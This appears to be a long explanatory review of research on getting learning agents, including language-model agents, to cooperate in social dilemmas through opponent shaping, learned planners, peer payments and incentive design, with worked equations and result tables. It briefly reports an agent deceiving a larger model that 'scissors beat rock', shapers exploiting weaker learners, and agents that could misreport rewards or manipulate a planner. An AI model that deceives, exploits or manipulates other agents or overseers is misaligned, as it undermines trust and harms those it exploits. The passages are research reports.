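| Selfishly trained | Selfishly trained | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Selfishly trained | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
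| Advantage Alignment | Selfishly trained | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The new agents did much better with each other than selfish agents did, and lost little to a selfish co-player. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators. Piche and colleagues then kept one of these agents fixed while training a selfish model against it, and the selfish model learned to cooperate. When the fixed agent was instead GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the selfish model learned to exploit it. Among other tricks, the selfish model claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model went along with this.

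The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs with Qwen ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo, a model from another family, broke down into malformed output. Piche and colleagues had their agents train partly against earlier versions of themselves, which adds some variety, but without the reciprocal term in the formula every run still ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of an agent may be too similar to have the same effect as the pool of random strategies used by Weis and colleagues. It is still unknown whether such a pool would lead language models to cooperate.

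Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied shaping, in which one agent influences how another learns, with a Gemma model of about two billion parameters. An ordinary learner updated its parameters after each 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so its reward included the effects of its play on the other model's learning. It also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which let it notice changes in its co-player. Two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the shaper steered its co-player into outcomes that the shaper could exploit. In Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, shaping improved coordination and raised the joint reward.

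### Is self-interest enough?

LOLA and the mixed pool show that agents can learn to cooperate while each maximises only its own reward, though not entirely without outside help. LOLA works best when agents can read each other's parameters. Advantage Alignment needs the co-player's rewards during training, and the agents of Weis and colleagues needed someone to fill half their games with random strategies. No planner intervenes once the agents are in use, but the people who train them do part of a planner's work beforehand.

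Self-interest also leads to cooperation only between agents that can put similar pressure on each other. A shaper that meets a weaker learner has an incentive to exploit it, as happened to the frozen agent in the second step of Weis and colleagues' experiment. Unequal ability may be common, since developers will release systems at different times and train them in different ways. The results are also clearest in games with two players and two moves, where it is obvious which move is cooperative. When models with a few billion parameters carry out a simple negotiation, the outcome already varies from one training run to the next.

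Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) give further reason for doubt in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. They built agents for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could separately adjust how well an agent predicts its co-player and how much it values the co-player's payoff. The second setting, λ, is the weight on the co-player's payoff, and the agent's own payoff has a weight of 1 − λ. With λ at 0, better prediction did not produce cooperation. The agents sustained cooperation when both had a high enough λ. Learning about the co-player helped modestly near the boundary between the uncooperative and cooperative regimes, but it did not replace valuing the co-player's payoff.

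This is consistent with the LOLA result, because a LOLA agent goes beyond predicting its co-player and calculates how its own policy will change the co-player's. Similarly, Albarracin and colleagues found that planning further ahead made their agents cooperate much more with a tit-for-tat partner, but slightly less when they expected little reciprocity. Foresight helps selfish agents cooperate when the co-player will respond to how it is treated. Otherwise, in these experiments, agents had to care about the co-player's payoff to cooperate.

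When one agent had a much higher λ than the other, the less concerned agent exploited it systematically. The payoffs in these experiments (5, 3, 1 and 0) worsen the problem because cooperating with a defector requires less concern than cooperating with a cooperator. In a single round, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and gives the other 3, which requires a λ above 0.4. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and gives the other 4, which requires a λ above only 0.2. An agent with λ = 0.3 would therefore cooperate with defectors but defect against cooperators. An agent using gradual tit-for-tat would withdraw its concern once the co-player stopped returning it, but only if the agent could tell indifference from bad luck or a misunderstanding.

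## Can a planner learn which rewards and punishments produce cooperation?

An agent that places no value on its co-player's payoff will still cooperate if the reward for doing so is large enough. Baumann and colleagues developed adaptive mechanism design, in which an outside planning agent learns which rewards and punishments produce cooperation by adjusting them step by step to raise social welfare. Baumann's thesis gives the fullest account of the method and includes a test of it on a larger game.

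### The game with a planner in it

Suppose N players are in a Markov game. In each round the planner sees the state of the game and every player's action, and then gives each player i a payment xᵢ, which can be negative. The player receives

rᵢ + xᵢ

where rᵢ is its reward from the game itself. The payments don't affect what happens next in the game. Welfare, W, is the sum of the players' expected rewards from the game alone, so the planner can't raise it just by giving out points.

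A planner with unlimited means could solve any such dilemma immediately by giving each player the sum of the others' rewards. Every player would then receive the group's total and have no reason to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the earlier examples (R = 3, P = 1, T = 4, S = 0), each player would get 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 if exactly one player defected and 2 for mutual defection. But the planner would have to hand out 6 points in every round of mutual cooperation, as many as the players earn from the game itself. Baumann and colleagues therefore limited the planner to 3 points per player per round in their main experiments and penalized it for what it handed out.

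### Looking ahead to the players' next step

An ordinary reinforcement learner could not learn the planner's role. It adjusts its parameters, θₚ, in the direction that raises its objective, but the planner's objective is welfare, which depends only on the players' current policies, not on θₚ. If both players cooperate a quarter of the time, welfare is 3 whether the planner offers a bonus of 0 or of 3. The bonus affects welfare only later, by changing what the players learn from the round.

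The planner therefore has to include the players' learning in its calculation. Let Vᵢ be player i's expected reward from the game and Xᵢ its expected payment from the planner, and let ∇ᵢ and ∇ₚ be slopes with respect to the player's and the planner's parameters. The derivation has three steps:

1. Each player follows the slope of everything it receives, with step size ηᵢ:

   Δθᵢ = ηᵢ(∇ᵢVᵢ + ∇ᵢXᵢ)

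2. The planner tries to maximise welfare as it will be after these updates. If the updates are small, this is approximately

   W + Σᵢ (Δθᵢ)ᵀ∇ᵢW

3. The planner takes the slope of this expression with respect to θₚ. W and Vᵢ don't depend directly on θₚ, so only the payments contribute, and with a step size of ηₚ the planner's update is

   Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ(∇ₚ∇ᵢXᵢ)ᵀ∇ᵢW

The last factor, ∇ᵢW, is the direction in which player i would change to benefit the group. The factor before it, ∇ₚ∇ᵢXᵢ, measures how changing the planner's parameters would alter the payments' push on that player. The planner strengthens payments that push a player in the direction that benefits the group, and weakens or reverses the others. LOLA inspired this look-ahead, but a LOLA agent uses it to raise its own reward.

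When payments are costly, the planner subtracts a penalty from its objective:

α√(X₁² + … + X_N²)

The penalty depends on the size of the expected reward or punishment and not on its sign, so the planner is penalized for punishing an agent just as it is for rewarding one.

### One step by hand

Suppose the planner has a single parameter b, the bonus it gives for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players cooperate with probability p, which starts at 0.25. As before, each player's slope is p(1 − p)(b − 1), which is positive when b exceeds 1.

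With a step size of 0.01, each player's θ will change by 0.001875(b − 1) in the next update. The slope of welfare with respect to either θ is 2p(1 − p), or 0.375. Welfare after the update will therefore be about

3 + 2 × 0.375 × 0.001875(b − 1) = 3 + 0.0014(b − 1)

Current welfare is 3 for any bonus b, but predicted welfare rises by 0.0014 for each point added to b, so the planner raises b. It does this even while b is below 1 and the players are still moving towards defection, because a larger bonus slows that movement.

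For other values of p, the planner's slope is 4η[p(1 − p)]², where η is the players' step size. The slope is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero when the players almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Without a planner, the players in the experiments ended up cooperating about 0.6% of the time. At that rate, the slope is about a thousandth of its value at 25%, so a planner introduced late has very little to learn from.

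Even a planner that is there from the start has to hurry. In this example, if the steps are small and b starts at 0, the bonus and the players' cooperation are linked by

b − b²/2 = 4ηₚ(0.25 − p)

If p falls to zero, the right-hand side reaches only ηₚ, the planner's step size. For the bonus b to reach 1, the left-hand side has to reach 1/2, so the planner needs a step size above 0.5. With a step size of 0.01, the bonus stalls at about 0.01 and the players learn to defect.

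Baumann and colleagues' planner succeeded even with a nominal step size of 0.01. It was a neural network that could set a different payment for each outcome, and its payments must have changed much more per step than b does here. The example is therefore a guide to the direction of learning, but not much of a guide to its speed.

### Three games, with and without the planner

The main experiments used pairs of the one-parameter learners described earlier. The planner, a network with a single layer, was present for 4,000 episodes. It knew the players' expected rewards exactly, and its cost parameter α was 0.0002. Baumann and colleagues then switched it off and let the players continue for another 4,000 episodes. The probabilities of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs, were:

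| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

With the planner, welfare came within 0.04 of its maximum of 6 in all three games. The results differed so much after the planner was switched off because mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium in Stag Hunt but not in the other two games.

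A learner moves towards cooperation when the planner's incentive (the bonus for cooperating plus any fine for defecting) is greater than the pressure to defect, which is q × greed + (1 − q) × fear, where q is the probability that the co-player cooperates.

| Game | Incentive needed at q = 0.25 | Incentive needed as q approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | none | 0.5 |
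| Stag Hunt | 0.5 | none |

In Stag Hunt, the planner only has to get both players to cooperate more than half the time. Each player then does better by cooperating, and mutual cooperation kept rising after the planner was removed. A temporary subsidy is enough in a game like this, where distrust is the only obstacle.

Chicken is the reverse, because the players need no encouragement at first, when each would rather give way than crash, but exploiting the other player becomes more tempting as cooperation spreads. The average of 53.8% had a standard deviation of 29.4 points across runs, so the players were probably still returning to defection when the experiment ended. Welfare averaged 5.728 at that point. Given the game's payoffs, this means that both players defected in only about 1% of plays and exactly one defected in about 45%, so one player was exploiting the other, much as happens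 without a planner.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the incentive to defect never goes away, cooperation had collapsed almost completely after 4,000 episodes. A learner that almost always cooperates changes slowly at first, for the same reason that the planner has trouble influencing one that almost always defects.

### From rewards to punishments

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first learned to reward cooperation. Greed and fear soon fell below zero in the modified game, so it was no longer a social dilemma. Once the players cooperated most of the time, the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on punishing defection.

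A bonus for cooperating and an equal fine for defecting change a learner's slope by the same amount, because the slope depends only on the difference in payoff between the two actions. Their average cost to the planner, however, depends on how often the player cooperates. If the player cooperates 25% of the time, a bonus of 1.5 costs an average of 0.375 per round, while a fine of 1.5 costs 1.125. At 99% cooperation, the bonus costs 1.485 and the fine 0.015. Rewarding cooperation is cheaper when the player cooperates less than half the time, and punishing defection is cheaper above that point.

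The planner's total intervention shrinks because it rarely has to punish anyone. At 98.7% mutual cooperation, each player defects about 0.65% of the time, so a fine of 2 per defection averages 0.013 points per player per round. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the fine for each defection has to stay above 1 for cooperation to last. Without it, cooperation collapses, as it did after the switch-off.

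The total amount of fines may also keep growing. With a constant fine, a gradient learner's probability of defecting falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The average fine per round then approaches zero, but each doubling of the number of rounds adds about the same amount to the total.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) examines these costs for a much wider class of learners. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The paper's mediator knows the game and an upper limit on each player's total regret, and this limit must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The mediator tries to steer the players to a chosen equilibrium with payments whose average per round shrinks to zero. This is impossible if the total payments have a fixed limit, because a player whose permitted regret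 keeps growing can turn down any fixed sum and still stay within its allowance.

In Stag Hunt, Baumann and colleagues' planner could stop paying altogether because the agents were gradient learners, which don't forgo payments in this way. The steering problem doesn't cover cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of that game.

The planner may set larger bonuses than it needs. In the one-parameter example, raising b by one point increases predicted welfare by 4η[p(1 − p)]² and the cost by about 1.4αp. Neither figure depends on b, so the rule doesn't make the planner stop at a bonus that is just large enough. It keeps raising the bonus to the limit, or lowers it to zero if the cost exceeds the benefit.

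Ji, Qin and Lei (2023) rebuilt Baumann and colleagues' method for a student project at ETH Zürich, reported in *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Their planner moved towards the maximum payment even when they penalised large payments. If they made the penalty too heavy, it paid nothing and the players defected. They attribute this to the first-order approximation, which makes the planner's objective linear in its payments. They measured payments somewhat differently from Baumann and colleagues, but their result suggests that whether payments shrink depends on the details of the implementation.

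### Redistribution and estimated values

Baumann and colleagues also tested two harder conditions. In one, the planner could only move points between the players. In the other, it had to estimate the expected rewards from play. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, followed by the average payments per round. Some averages exceed the cap of 3 points per player, so the payments must be totals for both players.

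| Planner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, exact values | 98.7%; 0.77 | 99.0%; 0.41 | 99.1%; 0.45 |
| Redistribution only, exact values | 91.4%; 0.61 | 98.9%; 0.31 | 69.2%; 0.19 |
| Unrestricted, estimated values | 61.3%; 3.31 | 52.2%; 2.65 | 96.0%; 4.89 |

Redistribution can remove the dilemma in principle. Suppose a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to pay 1.5 points to the cooperator. The defector then keeps 2.5 points, less than the 3 for mutual cooperation, so greed falls to −0.5. The cooperator gets 1.5, more than the 1 for mutual defection, so fear also falls to −0.5.

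Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution works well in Chicken because the planner mainly has to prevent one player from exploiting the other, and a transfer between them does that directly. They think the best intervention in Stag Hunt is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less attractive, which transfers can't do.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in Stag Hunt a transfer of just over half a point from a lone defector to the cooperator would be enough to turn the players towards cooperation from their starting point. The 69.2% average also has a standard deviation of 45.3 points, as would happen if seven of the ten runs reached about 99% and the other three ended near zero.

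So the planner probably succeeded in most runs and acted too late in the rest. In Stag Hunt, one player's cooperation raises welfare only if the other player cooperates too, so the planner's slope shrinks even faster than in the Prisoner's Dilemma as the players drift towards defection.

Estimating the values did more damage. To estimate how welfare changes with a player's θ, the planner multiplies the total reward in a play by a factor for the player's action, which is 1 − p for cooperation and −p for defection. At p = 0.25 the true slope is 0.375. A single play gives an estimate of 4.5 if both cooperate, 3 if only this player does, −1 if only the other does, and −0.5 if both defect. These estimates average to the true slope, but twelve plays in sixteen give a negative number, so a planner that updates after every play will often move in the wrong direction.

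Cooperation held up best in Stag Hunt, at 96.0%. Baumann and colleagues think this may be because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there, so the incentives needn't be very accurate. However, the incentives were large, with the planner giving out 4.89 of a possible 6 points per round.

Ji and colleagues got much better results with estimated values, and their players reached 100% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They attribute this to averaging over batches of 1,024 plays, where the original experiment used one play at a time. This is plausible, since averaging over 1,024 plays reduces the typical error in the slope above from about 1.8 to about 0.06. But they also changed the players' learning algorithm, the networks and the learning rate, so the batch size may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the earlier poor results with estimated values look more like a problem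 that larger samples can fix than a basic limit of the method.

### Larger games

With a planner, ten players in a Prisoner's Dilemma also learned to cooperate with high probability, and Baumann and colleagues conclude that the method scales easily. But this adds less to the two-player result than it seems to, because each player still gives up the same amount by cooperating and produces the same total benefit. The planner therefore faces the same problem with each of the ten players as it did with each of the two. It also had access to every player's actions and expected rewards.

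Coins is a harder test because the planner has to work out which behaviour counts as cooperation. In this game, a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. For his thesis, Baumann trained neural-network players on Coins for 250,000 episodes of 100 steps, in five separate runs. The planner had access to the full state, all actions and the players' exact value functions. At each step, it could give each player up to 1 point or take up to 1 point away.

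The total reward rose above the zero that two greedy players would average, though in some runs only slightly. The players took more coins of their own colour than of the other player's, but no run reached full cooperation. The gains were often unequal, and in one run a player's reward fell far below zero. Baumann suggests that the planner in that run may have been rewarding or punishing players for picking up coins of any colour, so that one player collected more of them. He calls the results mixed and the training brittle, and notes that learning took more than 100,000 episodes.

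One player ended up worse off. This can happen because the planner maximises only the sum of the two players' rewards, which can rise even when one of them loses.

When Ji and colleagues tried the original method in versions of Wolfpack and Gathering, training failed. They suspected that the players couldn't tell which of their actions had earned a payment, because the players learned only from a total for the whole episode. The researchers therefore changed the method to assess each action separately. Training then worked, but the wolves hunted together no more often than without a planner, and the planner made no difference in Gathering either.

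This is weak evidence against the method. The planner could give at most 0.05 per step, while an apple was worth 1 point and a joint catch was worth 5 points to each wolf, so its rewards may have been too small to change behavior. The students had also never trained reinforcement learners before. But their result agrees with Baumann's in Coins, where the planner could give as much as a coin was worth and still didn't produce dependable cooperation.

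### What the planner must know and control

The planner's rule uses the players' parameters and slopes. A developer who trains all the agents has access to these, but rival companies would have reasons to conceal them. Baumann and colleagues propose that the planner estimate a hidden policy from behaviour, choosing the parameters under which the observed actions would have been most likely:

θ̂ᵢ = argmax over θ of Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

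Here π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ takes the observed action aₜ in state sₜ. For the one-parameter learner, the planner estimates the probability of cooperation as the fraction of rounds in which the player cooperated, so 25 rounds out of 100 gives an estimate of 0.25.

Baumann and colleagues left tests of this variant to future work, and even the simple case has problems. The player keeps changing while the planner collects data, so old rounds are misleading and there are too few recent ones for a good estimate. A player that defects 0.65% of the time also has about a 50% chance of never defecting in 100 rounds. The planner would then estimate that the player always cooperates and that payments have no effect on it.

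The rule also assumes that the players are naive gradient learners. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* relaxes both this assumption and the need to see the players' parameters, since its mediator needs only a limit on their regret. More foresighted players could try to shape the planner, because it is a learner too. Mutual cooperation earns each player 6 points per round when the bonus is at its limit of 3, but only 3 points after the planner has switched to fines. A player that understood this might defect occasionally to keep the bonus. Baumann and colleagues' learners can't do this, because they follow the slope of their current reward and don't anticipate how the planner will respond.

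During training, a developer can add any number to an agent's reward. Outside training, the planner needs the power to collect fines and something to pay with that the agents or their owners value. An agent that has stopped learning will respond to a new payment only if its policy already takes payments into account. Baumann and colleagues recommend building agents whose intentions are as transparent as possible and which others can reward or punish using few resources. They also suggest that a planner might change the game in other ways, such as by giving players better means of punishing defectors.

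Finally, the players have to be able to trust the planner. In *Mechanism design for AI*, Baumann imagines "policing AIs" that stop other agents from doing harm, and describes the planner as a simplified version of this. But the planner's rule works for any objective. If W were the planner's own income, the rule would steer the players towards whatever earned the planner most. Even a well-meaning planner needs to know the players' true rewards, which the experiments give it. If it had to ask the players, they might gain by misreporting their rewards, which is the classical problem of mechanism design. The planner would also have to decide whose rewards to include in the sum.

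## Has learned incentive design worked beyond small games?

Incentive schemes have since produced cooperation among a dozen learning agents, across simulated networks of 50 and in small groups of people. The most successful ones had advantages that a planner among rival companies might lack, such as honest reports of every agent's reward or a hand-written rule to imitate at the start. They also differ from Baumann and colleagues' planner in who hands out the rewards and how much of the players' learning the designer can observe.

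### Agents that pay each other

Players can do without a planner if they reward one another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built agents that do this and tested them in a game called Escape Room. One of two players can earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Ordinary selfish learners fail to get the door open. If the player at the door gave the other slightly more than 1 point for pulling the lever, both would gain.

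Adding a "give reward" move to each agent's list of actions works poorly, for the same reason that an ordinary learner can't do the planner's job: a payment has its effect only later, once the recipient has learned from it. Yang and colleagues therefore separated paying from acting. Each agent has a second network, with parameters φᵢ, that sets its payments to the others according to what they do. Training repeats three steps:

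1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its reward from the game plus whatever the others pay it.
2. Each agent j updates its policy in the usual way, to new parameters θ̂ⱼ.
3. The agents play again with their new policies, and each payer i changes φᵢ in the direction

   Σⱼ (∇_φᵢ θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ ∇ⱼVᵢ − α∇_φᵢ Lᵢ

Vᵢ is the payer's own reward from the game in the second episode, Lᵢ is the total it paid out in the first, and α sets how much that total counts. The first factor measures how the payments changed a recipient's policy, and the second measures how that change affects the payer. Baumann and colleagues' planner uses a similar product, with welfare in place of Vᵢ. That planner predicts the players' next update, whereas these payers measure the result after the update.

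In 20 runs of Escape Room, pairs of these agents came close to the best possible total of 9 points. Groups of three, in which two must pull the lever, came close to their best total of 8. Agents with the extra "give reward" move sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely from run to run.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two payers reached nearly full cooperation. A payer matched with an ordinary learner paid the learner to cooperate and defected itself. Their combined reward was about −3 points per round, compared with −4 for mutual defection and −2 for mutual cooperation. Given the payoffs, the learner gains from this deal if it is paid more than 1 point, while the payer's reward from the game rises by 2, so the payer can keep nearly all of the deal's surplus.

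Yang and colleagues also used Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river. With two agents, one learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they scored nearly as much as agents trained centrally on the joint reward. But the harvester's rewards to the cleaner could become less accurate. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste, probably because the cleaner no longer missed, so the harvester had no recent misses to learn from.

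In one variant, the agents estimated each other's policies from behaviour, as Baumann and colleagues had suggested but not tested. The agents still solved Escape Room, though more slowly. However, they needed to know each other's observations and rewards.

The payments were also easier to make than real ones. Paying didn't reduce the payer's score in the game, the expense counted only in the penalty in step 3, and recipients couldn't refuse.

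### When the rewards change

A fixed payment for cooperation may become too small if the game's payoffs grow. Suppose an agent pays 1 point for cooperation, and then every payoff in the game grows tenfold. The dilemma is the same, but the payment no longer covers what a player gives up by cooperating.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIVE, a rule by which agents exchange differences in reward instead of a set amount. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported figure. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and a neighbour subtracts the corresponding difference from its own.

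If there is one neighbour and only one report, the reporting agent receives the neighbour's average reward in place of its own, so repeatedly harming the neighbour lowers what the agent receives. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating then earns 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator, and 4 instead of 1 against a defector. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change which action is better.

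Altmann and colleagues tested the DRIVE rule in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in Harvest, where 12 agents share apples that stop growing back if the agents pick them all. They ran each method 20 times for 40,000 episodes. With stable rewards, DRIVE and an older method, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, were the most cooperative in both versions of Coins and in Harvest. The older method did slightly better than DRIVE in Harvest.

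The experimenters then changed the rewards during training, increasing them to five times their original size in one test and shrinking them to about 2% of it in another. DRIVE was hardly affected by either change. When the rewards swung repeatedly towards zero, cooperation dipped and recovered. The fixed tokens got worse in every case except one, and sometimes did worse than no incentives. The learned payments of Yang and colleagues held up in four-player Coins but got worse in the other games.

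DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. A defector that doesn't report its reward may escape the penalty for a time, though Altmann and colleagues argue that it gains no stable advantage. A false reply is more serious, because it can penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong. The agents' developers also have to agree to train them on the adjusted rewards, and a company whose agent profits from defection has little reason to do so.

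### Designers that watch a whole learning run

Baumann and colleagues' planner looks one update ahead. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a designer on the whole course of its co-players' learning. In an inner loop, the co-players start from random policies and learn while the designer's rule stays fixed. In an outer loop, the designer changes its rule to raise the total reward it collects over that run.

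They computed this change in two ways. The first takes the slope of the designer's total reward through every update the co-players made (a meta-gradient), which requires access to the co-players' inner workings. The second tries 256 slightly altered versions of the rule, tests each in a full learning run, and moves the rule towards the versions that did well. It needs no such access, but 10,000 changes to the rule take 2.56 million learning runs, so a designer could do this only with simulated players.

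In 12 two-player matrix games, the designer was one of the players and pursued its own reward. It matched the best alternative strategy in 11 of them and clearly beat all the alternatives in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results give only the designer's reward, so they don't show whether its co-player also did well or was extorted.

The designer acted more like a planner in a game about a shared investment. Four players each decide how much of their money to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the designer divides it among them to raise their average income. If the designer splits the fund equally, a player who invests 1 point gets back only 0.4, so keeping the point pays better.

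The designer can solve this dilemma with a simple rule that pays players in proportion to what they contribute, so that each invested point returns 1.6. The learned rule still produced higher average income over the ten rounds, presumably because players began to contribute sooner. Under the proportional rule, a simulated player with an endowment of 0.3 raises the share it invests by only 0.018 per step, or 0.18 over the whole run.

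Balaguer and colleagues then tested the rules on 236 groups of four people, who earned real money. The learned rule again did better than the alternatives. However, the analysis left out 39% of the responses because the software had filled in random choices for people who dropped out. The result supports using simulated learners to design rules for people, at least for ten rounds of one simple game.

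### Planners in networks

Koster and colleagues took this approach further in 2025 by training a planner on data from human players and on programs that imitated them. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) describes that work as part of "deep mechanism design", the use of deep reinforcement learning to find social and economic policies. The 2026 study replaces the small group with a network of 50 simulated individuals.

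Each individual shares a pool of resources with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to every pool they belong to, the pools grow by up to half, and the planner divides the proceeds. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. An individual whose resources fall too low can no longer cooperate, even if it otherwise would.

Equal division rewards free-riders, and cooperation falls almost to zero. Division in proportion to contributions keeps about half the population cooperating, but anyone who defects receives nothing and becomes too poor to contribute again. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one individual has everything, reaches about 0.65. On a network with a few highly connected members, nearly everyone cooperates under the learned planner, and the Gini coefficient is about 0.3.

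The planner couldn't discover this by itself. In eight training runs without guidance, cooperation averaged 5% and never rose above 90%. When the planner began by imitating three hand-written rules, seven of eight runs succeeded. One of those rules, from Koster and colleagues, shifted between equal and proportional division. When the planner had only the equal and proportional rules to imitate, all eight runs failed. A few bad decisions at the start can leave a population of defectors that is hard to return to cooperation. Similarly, Baumann and colleagues' planner gets almost no signal from players who nearly always defect.

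The planner had trained on 200-step episodes. When Oin and colleagues ran it for 20,000 steps on new networks, cooperation eventually declined on two of the four network types and inequality rose. They then fitted a simpler rule to the planner's decisions. In some conditions, the rule lets poorly connected members keep more of the pools centred on them. It distributes resources mostly by contribution in the middle of the range, and more equally around well-connected members when resources are plentiful. This rule sustained high cooperation on all four network types, so the planner was more useful for finding a good rule than for running the system.

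### Promises that cost little

Apart from DRIVE, these methods find incentives by trial and error. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011, first published in 2004) worked out the smallest payment needed to get rational players to act as desired. The outside party offering the payment can't change the rules or fine anyone. It can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and the players have to believe the promises.

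In their example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and each provider slows down if both choose it:

| | User 2 picks fast | User 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 picks fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| User 1 picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outside party wants the users to choose different providers. It promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both pick fast, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both pick slow. User 1 now does better with the fast provider, getting 13 instead of 4 if user 2 picks fast, and 6 instead of 2 if user 2 picks slow. User 2 does better with the slow provider, getting 4 instead of 3 if user 1 picks fast, and 12 instead of 6 if user 1 picks slow. They choose different providers, so the outside party never pays. Promises of just over 1 to user 1 and just over 4 to user 2 would have been enough.

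For any outcome z, the lowest possible payment is

k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)]

The bracket is what player i would gain by switching from its part of z to another action xᵢ while the others keep their actions the same. The formula adds up each player's largest gain, counting it as zero if no switch would benefit that player. So a promise can be free only if z is already a Nash equilibrium.

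The formula gives 2 points per round for mutual cooperation in Baumann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in their Chicken game and 0 in their Stag Hunt. After they removed their planner, cooperation persisted better in the games with lower figures. Their planner spent an average of only 0.77 points per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it could also impose fines, which Monderer and Tennenholtz rule out.

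Learners may not recognise the best action at once, so a promise alone might not change their behaviour. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* adds a small payment for playing the desired action and compensates players when others deviate, so that the desired action is best whatever the others do. As the players settle on it, compensation becomes rare, leaving nearly only the small payment.

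How quickly the average payment falls depends on what the mediator can see. If the players' regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, then in a matrix game the average payment and the distance from the desired equilibrium both shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the average payment takes 16 times as many rounds, and the total paid grows eightfold. The same bound holds in games with several successive moves if the mediator sees each player's complete strategy, including what the player would have done in situations that never arose.

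If the mediator sees only the moves the players actually make, no fixed limit on the payment per round is high enough in general. If the limit rises slowly, the rate becomes T^(−1/8), so halving the average takes 256 times as many rounds. The constants also depend on the number of positions that could arise. A version of Coins with four moves per player has 16 joint moves at each step, and therefore 16^100 possible sequences over 100 steps. The theorem shows that steering is possible in principle, but its guarantee is weak for a game of that size.

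### Changing the agents instead of paying them

A developer who controls every agent can skip payments and change what the agents pursue. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) wanted agents that would preserve a shared apple tree even after a shock. They recorded 500 episodes of random play in which some apples disappeared halfway through, and scored how well the group coped in each, based on consumption, remaining apples, inequality and the time between meals. They fitted a reward function that gave higher-scoring episodes more reward, and trained two agents on this reward plus the apples each one ate.

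In tests with three kinds of disruption, the agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes. They also ate more apples than agents rewarded only for their own apples. On a larger map with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 under ordinary training. Their resilience score was not significantly higher than that of ordinary training on the larger map, or that of QMIX, an existing method for training teams, on the small map.

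Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues chose this reward from 27 versions. It used six hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest apple, and did better than versions that learned from the raw state. Some of the other versions had high resilience scores because the agents hardly ate anything, so a designer who looked only at the score might have chosen one of them.

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) used language models for the design work. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a program to control all the agents in a game. A second, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the first model's instructions, feedback and tools, tested the result and kept changes that raised a chosen measure of welfare.

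In Cleanup, ten agents earned an average total of 1.93 points per step under the hand-designed set-up with Gemini and 0.86 with Sonnet. The redesigned versions raised this to 3.20 with Gemini and 3.12 with Sonnet, while a method that improved only the prompt reached 1.34 and 1.04. About half of the researcher's redesigns failed to improve the result, often because they gave the first model too many hints or too much feedback, or had it revise a working program too many times.

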